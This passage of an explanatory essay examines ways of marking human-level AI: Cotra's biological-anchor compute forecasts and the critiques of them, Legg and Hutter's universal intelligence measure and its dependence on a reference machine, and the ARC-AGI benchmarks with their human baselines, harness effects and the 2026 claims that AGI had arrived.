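Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *grokking bioanchors*, gives the median for each anchor after Cotra's adjustments. It differs from Alexander's review on which of two network anchors gets 15% of the weight and which gets 20%.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
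|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The anchors' highest median is ten trillion times their lowest, so they mark human level very imprecisely.

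### From a training run to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra projected three trends that would make such runs affordable:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
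- The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

If both halvings take 2.5 years, the cost of the 10³³ run falls by a factor of four in that time. The rising budget then covers it around 2040, at about $170 billion. Cotra did a more elaborate version of this calculation for the whole range of anchors and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

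Changing the human mark moves the date much less than the table might suggest. In the simple calculation, raising the mark tenfold delays the crossing by only about two and a half years, as long as the trends haven't reached their limits. When Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP and substituted his own rates of progress, the median moved only to about 2065.

### Whether brains and networks share a unit

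In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

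On his account, the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be usefully graphed. The brain shows how much computing power was needed using evolution's methods, which are nothing like an engineer's.

Yudkowsky likens comparing brains and chips by operations to comparing them by energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will reach human level when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations seems more sensible only because we know less about how either one turns operations into thought. One known difference is that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times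 a second, so a brain can do only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognize something. It compensates by doing a huge number of steps in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and some tasks take much less computation that way.

The energy comparison weakens Cotra's argument less than it seems to. AI performance improves in a regular way with training compute, and energy matters mainly because computation requires it, so compute is a reasonable quantity to extrapolate. But a scaling law relates a network only to larger networks of the same kind, not to brains. Cotra still needs a reason to think that 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in a network is roughly equivalent to 10¹⁵ in a brain, and her evidence is the comparison with bees and other natural systems.

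Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result at a steady rate. He reckons Cotra's rate implies that researchers with 2006 methods could have matched any AI result of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computation. He doesn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers.

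### Bounding the date

Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, says that Cotra's method doesn't have to identify the year when transformative AI will arrive. If it did, many of these criticisms would invalidate it. He contrasts the method with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as whether developers can find suitable training data. It also assumes that someone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, which Karnofsky doesn't expect.

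Karnofsky uses the calculation to decide which dates would be surprising. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. They would also have had 40 years to find cheaper methods. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and could sympathize with estimates anywhere from 25% to 75%. By 2100 developers could afford as many operations as all animals in history have performed, and he put the chance by then at two in three. He gave at least a 10% chance by 2036.

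This answers the objection that engineers won't copy evolution, since a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. But the date is an upper bound only if the expensive method works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, the price of a brain-sized run wouldn't put an upper bound on the date.

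In the essay, Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own position through an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy. If the compute-intensive method might fail, the calculation gives no upper bound, but then he can't also say that it predictably overestimates how long AI will take. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection was partly fair. He revised his claim to say that the calculation provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that he expected it sooner for separate reasons.

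### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. His numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data and projections from Epoch. Crox's main finding concerns *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

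| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is their total divided by their figure for algorithms. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out that developers would run each training job for longer. Their error on algorithms makes up about three-quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude.

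Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match a landmark program called AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for a transformative model because researchers could not optimize for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the rate varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks and is faster on hard ones. Even 16 months would have been too slow, since tripling efficiency every year halves the required computation in less than eight months. Cotra said in the report that she spent the least time on this input, and she called the estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report.

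These growth rates give very different dates for reaching a distant threshold. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, so a threshold of 10³³ FLOP was ten orders of magnitude away. Training compute would reach it in 18 years if it grew 3.6 times a year, and in just under ten if it grew 10.7 times a year. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

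Yudkowsky, one of the critics, expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, and Alexander thinks that hadn't happened by early 2026. The closest thing was a change around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering. Alexander considers this too small to explain the error. But it exposes a gap in the metric, because training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had complained earlier that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the price and algorithm trends. That made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

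### What the outcome says about the human mark

The errors were in the trends. Crox's corrected date of 2030 uses the same kind of human mark, so the correction doesn't show whether the mark is in the right place. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. He allows that the average of the anchors may have ended up somewhere sensible by luck.

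The arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would be weak evidence for the anchors. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so a threshold a hundred times higher or lower would have moved the predicted date by only about two years. An error in the growth trends could easily shift the date by as much and hide a mistake in the threshold.

Developers have already passed some of the lower marks, including Moravec's and the unadjusted lifetime count of 10²⁴ FLOP. Google passed the lifetime count by 2022 with PaLM, a language model whose training compute Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Passing them didn't produce human-level AI, so matching a raw biological count isn't sufficient. Cotra never claimed it was, and her adjustment had already raised the lifetime mark above PaLM's training compute.

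Few compute figures exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so comparing them with the other anchors requires extrapolation. Liu's figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison uses effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress. Extending either GPT-3 or GPT-4 to 2026 at Epoch's rates gives 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, but a hundred to a thousand times below the lowest anchor for a brain-sized network and more than eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

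That estimate applies one rate of algorithmic progress to every task, although the rate varies widely between tasks. If training efficiency triples every year, it grows 729-fold in six years, while at Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year it grows about fivefold. Developers can count a model's physical operations exactly, but to convert them to 2020 operations they have to choose a task on which to measure the savings from better algorithms, and nobody has measured those savings for transformative AI.

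## A formal measure of intelligence over all environments

The Direct Approach and biological anchors both start from people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) instead defines intelligence without mentioning humans, so that a person, a dog and a chess program could all be placed on the same scale.

IQ tests couldn't provide that scale. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and the tests assume that the person doesn't just rely on tricks that work only on IQ questions. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment by Sanghi and Dowe in which simple programs scored about as well on IQ tests as a person would.

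### The measure

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. Its inner workings don't matter, and Legg and Hutter explicitly allow it to be a person pressing keys.

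An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. Always guessing "one" wins half the time if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, including chess, mazes and countless games of no interest to people.

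V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, skill at chess would count for 2^(−1000) of a point.

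Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, even though a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 next.

Nobody can compute the sum. Finding an environment's K requires checking whether any shorter program describes it, and there is no general method for determining whether a running program will ever finish. Even if every K were known, a tester would still have infinitely many environments to try.

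The formula also ignores how much computation the agent uses. A huge table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well, so the measure could mark only human-level performance, however much computation that took. François Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

### Placing agents on the scale

Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low because it can only play chess. They rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Agents that remember more steps, or plan further ahead, score higher.

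AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

Legg and Hutter were much less sure how people would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but the human brain is specialized for the information that human senses provide. They wondered whether people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, and said it was difficult to know without experiments.

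Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that a computer can run. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. This procedure produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps without responding to an action. They ran every remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

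They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the ranking from worst to best was:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
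5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order, which is mild evidence that the test measures something sensible. The ranking depended on how much practice the agents got, because MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials.

Legg and Veness didn't test any people. At one action per second, a single trial of 100,000 steps would take a person almost 28 hours, and 10,000 trials would take about 32 years without sleep. A rough human score would need far fewer trials, but the environments might be an obstacle. Many of those they looked at from programs about 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible to them.

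Other researchers have tried related tests on people. In the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, people continue letter sequences of calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder ones reach 14. Legg and Hutter describe the human results as intuitively reasonable, but object that the test-taker only predicts a pattern and never has to act or explore. In an interactive test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than basic Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those small environments suited algorithms better than people.

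If that suspicion is right, the interactive test has the same problem as next-token prediction, and the human score on it is far too low to indicate human-level AI.

### How the programming language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call the chosen language, or the idealized computer that runs it, the *reference machine*. Kolmogorov complexity (K) is nearly independent of this choice, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But the measure uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes an environment's weight eightfold, and 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

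Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. A human scores 0.9 on X and 0.3 on Y, and an AI system scores 0.5 and 1.0. The first machine describes X in 2 bits and Y in 5, and the second describes X in 5 bits and Y in 2.

| | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Human total | System total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.234 | 0.156 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.103 | 0.266 |

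The system is below human level on the first machine and well above it on the second, although neither the person nor the system has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can be large. The paper describes an environment in which an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI never gets any reward again, while an agent that takes any other first action gets the maximum reward forever. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and some reference machine gives it almost all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that any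 agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

Another of their constructions applies to the human-level mark. Take a person and an AI system that behave differently at some point. An environment can replay the events up to that point, then reward the person's choice forever and punish the system's, or the reverse. If the reference machine gives one of these environments enough weight, that environment decides the ranking. So unless the system behaves exactly like the person, some reference machines rank the person higher and others rank the system higher. The system also can't match the person in *every* computable environment without copying them exactly.

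Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the simplest machines by looking at how easily each machine simulates the others, but the distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

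In practice, the ranking may be more stable than these proofs suggest. Legg and Veness got similar results when they varied the size of BF's alphabet or the order of its outputs. But these were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness agreed that other machines needed testing.

Choosing a machine means choosing which environments matter. Legg and Veness point out that a language built around lists would favour environments with a list structure, while a very complex machine could resemble the real world and weight each challenge by how often it comes up. The second seems better for marking human-level AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with prior knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. But whoever builds such a machine has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts,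 and the formula was supposed to avoid that decision.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues cite universal intelligence as a definition that is presented as neutral while the values built into it go unexamined.

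### Generality and whether humans have it

A single total also does not show how an agent earned its points. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a separate metric for generality in 2021. They define *capability* as how much an agent can do overall, and *generality* as how consistently it succeeds at tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. One agent solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while another solves half of each. Both solve 50 tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first agent is more general because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty. Defining human level would then require two numbers, one for capability and one for generality, and an AI system with uneven abilities could reach the first long before the second. The result would depend on how the testers measure difficulty, since a task that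 is easy for people may be hard for a machine.

"Generality" has many other meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can already do and its capacity to be trained for any task.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, uses a much stricter definition, calling an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that humans fail this test. In one of his examples, which comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain and reconnects them in a random order. The person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that didn't rely on this would be unaffected. Yampolskiy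 also mentions programs that can tell a person's age and sex, and whether they smoke, from a picture of the retina.

These examples make a good case that humans aren't general in LeCun's sense, but they don't count against the idea of a human level. Human-level AI only has to match people at tasks people can do, and LeCun says there may be such a thing, though he denies that there is such a thing as AGI. Leike and Hutter's environments also suggest that the strict standard is too demanding for any agent. No agent does best everywhere, because for every agent, some environment punishes its first action forever.

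Yampolskiy claims that, by Legg's definition, modern AI may already be smarter than any human. He imagines combining all existing systems into one agent, which he thinks would beat any individual human on average across all possible problems. He gives no calculation, and the result would depend on the choice of reference machine.

### Whether a program could certify AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar extends the problem of weighting to AGI in general. He treats AGI as relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources. He proves that an agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another by putting all the probability first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly.

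He concludes that a predicted date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't rule out a threshold once the forecaster has specified them.

Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can stop an agent from qualifying, but his theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%, moving less than 4% of the probability can't make the agent fail the breadth requirement.

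His best-known kind of result, undecidability, comes from Rice's theorem in computer science. Rice's theorem says that no program can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has some property of behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Majumdar applies this to AGI with the following assumptions:

- Agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and a computer can simulate their interaction within the budget.
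- AGI depends only on an agent's behaviour, and some agents qualify while others don't.
- The certifier works from the agent's description, always gives an answer, and is never wrong about any agent in the class.

Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and its proof depends on such programs. Majumdar's agents must stay within limits on computation and time, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. If the list of tasks is finite and every trial ends, a certifier could run the agent on each task and compute its score. For an infinite family of tasks, the conclusion might still hold, but it would need a different proof.

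Even a valid proof wouldn't rule out practical tests. It would show that no certifier can be right about every conceivable agent, but experimenters want to know about one particular system and can accept a small chance of error. If they draw 9,600 pass-or-fail tasks at random from a fixed distribution, the measured success rate will be within about one percentage point of the true rate 95% of the time. Majumdar acknowledges that systems can improve on finite benchmarks and that this progress is meaningful.

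### The use of a measure that nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would let someone compress it. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, a sequence with an obvious pattern could count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define the ideal clearly and keep improving the tests.

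The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks. A developer can build a system around a fixed list of questions, and if the list defines intelligence, nobody can say the system has cheated. Legg and Veness's test is harder to exploit because it can generate new environments for each trial. Despite their negative results, Leike and Hutter say AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

The comparison with randomness fails when the reference machine changes. Changing it alters the complexity of a sequence by a bounded number of bits, which doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random. But the same change can reverse whether a person or an AI system ranks as more intelligent. Testing more environments would give a more accurate human score for a given reference machine, but it wouldn't help testers decide which reference machine to use.

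## Learning unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected any scale that makes no reference to people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a measure has to cover a definite set of tasks, and that the tasks people can do are the only set anyone knows how to assess. He also wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how skilled it already is.

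He objects to measuring skill because developers can give a program skill at one task without giving it a general ability to learn. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But a chess program may owe its skill to rules its programmers wrote or to a practically unlimited number of practice games, so its skill is little evidence that it could learn anything else.

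Chollet's formula gives each task a contribution of roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and averages this over all the tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts learning the task, and *experience* is the information it gets from practice. *Generalization difficulty* is high when practice reveals little about the situations the system will face later. The value is how much the tester cares about the task. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

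Like Legg and Hutter's, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, that tries to hold the bottom of the fraction constant. To control priors, the puzzles rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think humans are born with. It covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles therefore contain no words, arrows, or pictures of real things such as cats. To control experience, every puzzle in the final test is new to both the test-taker and its developers, and comes with only a few examples.

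The score is just the percentage of puzzles solved. It reflects learning efficiency only as long as those controls work.

### From coloured grids to small video games

In the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of Chollet's tasks, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must also choose the size of the answer grid and get every cell right.

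The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its tasks require taking several steps, applying rules in order, or interpreting symbols. For example, a task might include a small key that pairs shapes with colours, which the test-taker must use to recolour the rest of the grid. People need about half a minute for a task in the first version and a few minutes for one in the second.

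ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover what the keys do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning, over nine levels that get harder. The first level of each game is a tutorial that a player can sometimes solve by pressing keys at random.

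The score for these games depends on how many actions the player takes, including exploratory ones. It directly measures experience within the game, but doesn't count the player's thinking or any training before the game began.

### Where the human scores came from

ARC Prize listed a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that these numbers measure different things. The 98% is the higher score of two people who attempted all 100 private tasks. The other person scored 97%, and between them they solved every task. ARC Prize said nothing else about the two, and the post assumes they weren't typical. An independent study of 1,729 online crowd-workers found average scores of 64% on the public evaluation tasks and 76% on the easier training tasks.

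The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 means that every task was solved by somebody. No individual is known to have solved them all. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize tested about 400 people in person, mostly in San Diego. On average, nine or ten people attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Even that may be too high for the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. The post on human baselines estimates an average of 53% or lower, based on the number of solvers read off a chart.

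The rule that two people must succeed also lets in some tasks that most people can't do. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there's about a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the task stays in. But the payment scheme may have lowered people's scores. Participants earned $5 per solved task in a 90-minute session, so they could earn more by giving up quickly on hard tasks.

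ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar rule. Ten members of the public in San Francisco tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. As a baseline for AI systems, ARC Prize used the median number of actions taken on each level by the people who completed it.

### Why the average person scores 48% when humans score 100%

*VISTA* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, gives the official score for a completed level as

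level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the player took. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the sixth level has six times the weight of the first, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the average over all the games.

On this scale, 100% is the score of an imaginary player who finishes every level of every game in the median number of actions, though real people often don't finish.

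The 48% comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a July post about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score from ARC Prize's gameplay logs but didn't show the calculation. The estimate is plausible given the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. People made 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 (42%) reached the end. A player who clears four of a game's six levels in exactly the baseline number of actions scores 10/21, or 48%. A player who clears all six but takes one and a half times the baseline number of actions scores 44%.

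The human baseline also leaves out players who got stuck. Only 2 of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the headline comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees the human score. That is a fair criticism of the headline, which compares an imaginary player with real systems. It doesn't explain away the gap at launch, since 48% is still far above 1%.

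ARC Prize has changed its human baseline once. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and beating it earned no extra credit. On some levels that player had been lucky, so in April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It said these changes raised both human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that ARC Prize also republished fifteen games. *Witness* (2026), a separate set of puzzle games, uses the formula but sets 100% at the mean for members of its own team who hadn't seen the rules.

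### What happened as systems reached the marks

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a huge amount of computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and the jump came from that change rather than from the growth in model size of the preceding years. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have missed it.

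The preview did better than the average crowd-worker and worse than ARC Prize's two testers, so whether it had reached human level depended on which humans it was compared with. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released was cheaper to run. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low setting and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. People averaged 64% on the first test and 60% on the second, so the harder tasks revealed a difference between o3 and people that the first test had partly hidden.

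AI systems took less time to match people on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about 53%, roughly the average person's score, at a cost of $1.90 per task. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. The post on human baselines says its author hadn't thought scores that high were possible, because some tasks seemed to have more than one reasonable answer.

By then, ARC Prize doubted that the puzzles still controlled for experience. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that ARC tasks assign to numbers, although nobody had told it about ARC or the colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in Gemini 3's training. Developers could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. They had a reason to try, since four leading laboratories reported ARC scores for their models in 2025,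 according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If they did, a high score could once again reflect skill gained through practice.

ARC Prize therefore kept 110 of the 135 games in the third version private, and made them harder than the public ones and deliberately different. At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026.

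The squared formula makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a system finishes every level, and each round of improvements halves the number of actions it needs, from eight times the human baseline to four times, then twice, then the baseline itself. Its scores would be about 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%. In practice, the first score would be zero, because ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out that a system loses no credit for thinking longer.

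### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Developers can set how much reasoning Astra does before it acts, and the results from the two harnesses differed greatly at every setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
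| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from earlier actions. Models like Astra reason privately before they act. The standard harness doesn't keep that reasoning from one action to the next, so the model has to rely on the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and compresses the earlier parts of the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which dropped the oldest messages. Keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing old messages raised the score to 38.3%.

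ARC Prize had originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it held that a true AGI wouldn't need people to build special software for each new task. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. This was good evidence for the policy, because it showed that the people who built the harness had supplied some of the intelligence behind the higher score.

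The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features available to any developer using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it uses the same memory settings in ChatGPT. A person who forgot every thought after each move and kept only a few notes would also play badly, and no human tester had to play that way. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness.

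Astra falls clearly short of human level in one of the four pairings of harness and human mark, when it uses the standard harness and is measured against ARC Prize's mark of 100%. That mark represents a hypothetical player who never fails a level. With the other harness, Astra is at human level by the same mark. Its 62.7% with the standard harness is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester. The 48% comes from the easier public games, so the average person would probably score lower on the games Astra played.

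With the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. But Astra cost far more than human testers did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they won.

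### Claims that AGI had arrived

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later see Astra as the model with which AGI was created, and pointed to its ability to operate a computer as well as its ARC score. A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang's statement is weak evidence about Astra because he had already said AGI was here around the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported.

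ARC Prize was enthusiastic about the result. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But in its own post, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that evidence for calling the model AGI was lacking.

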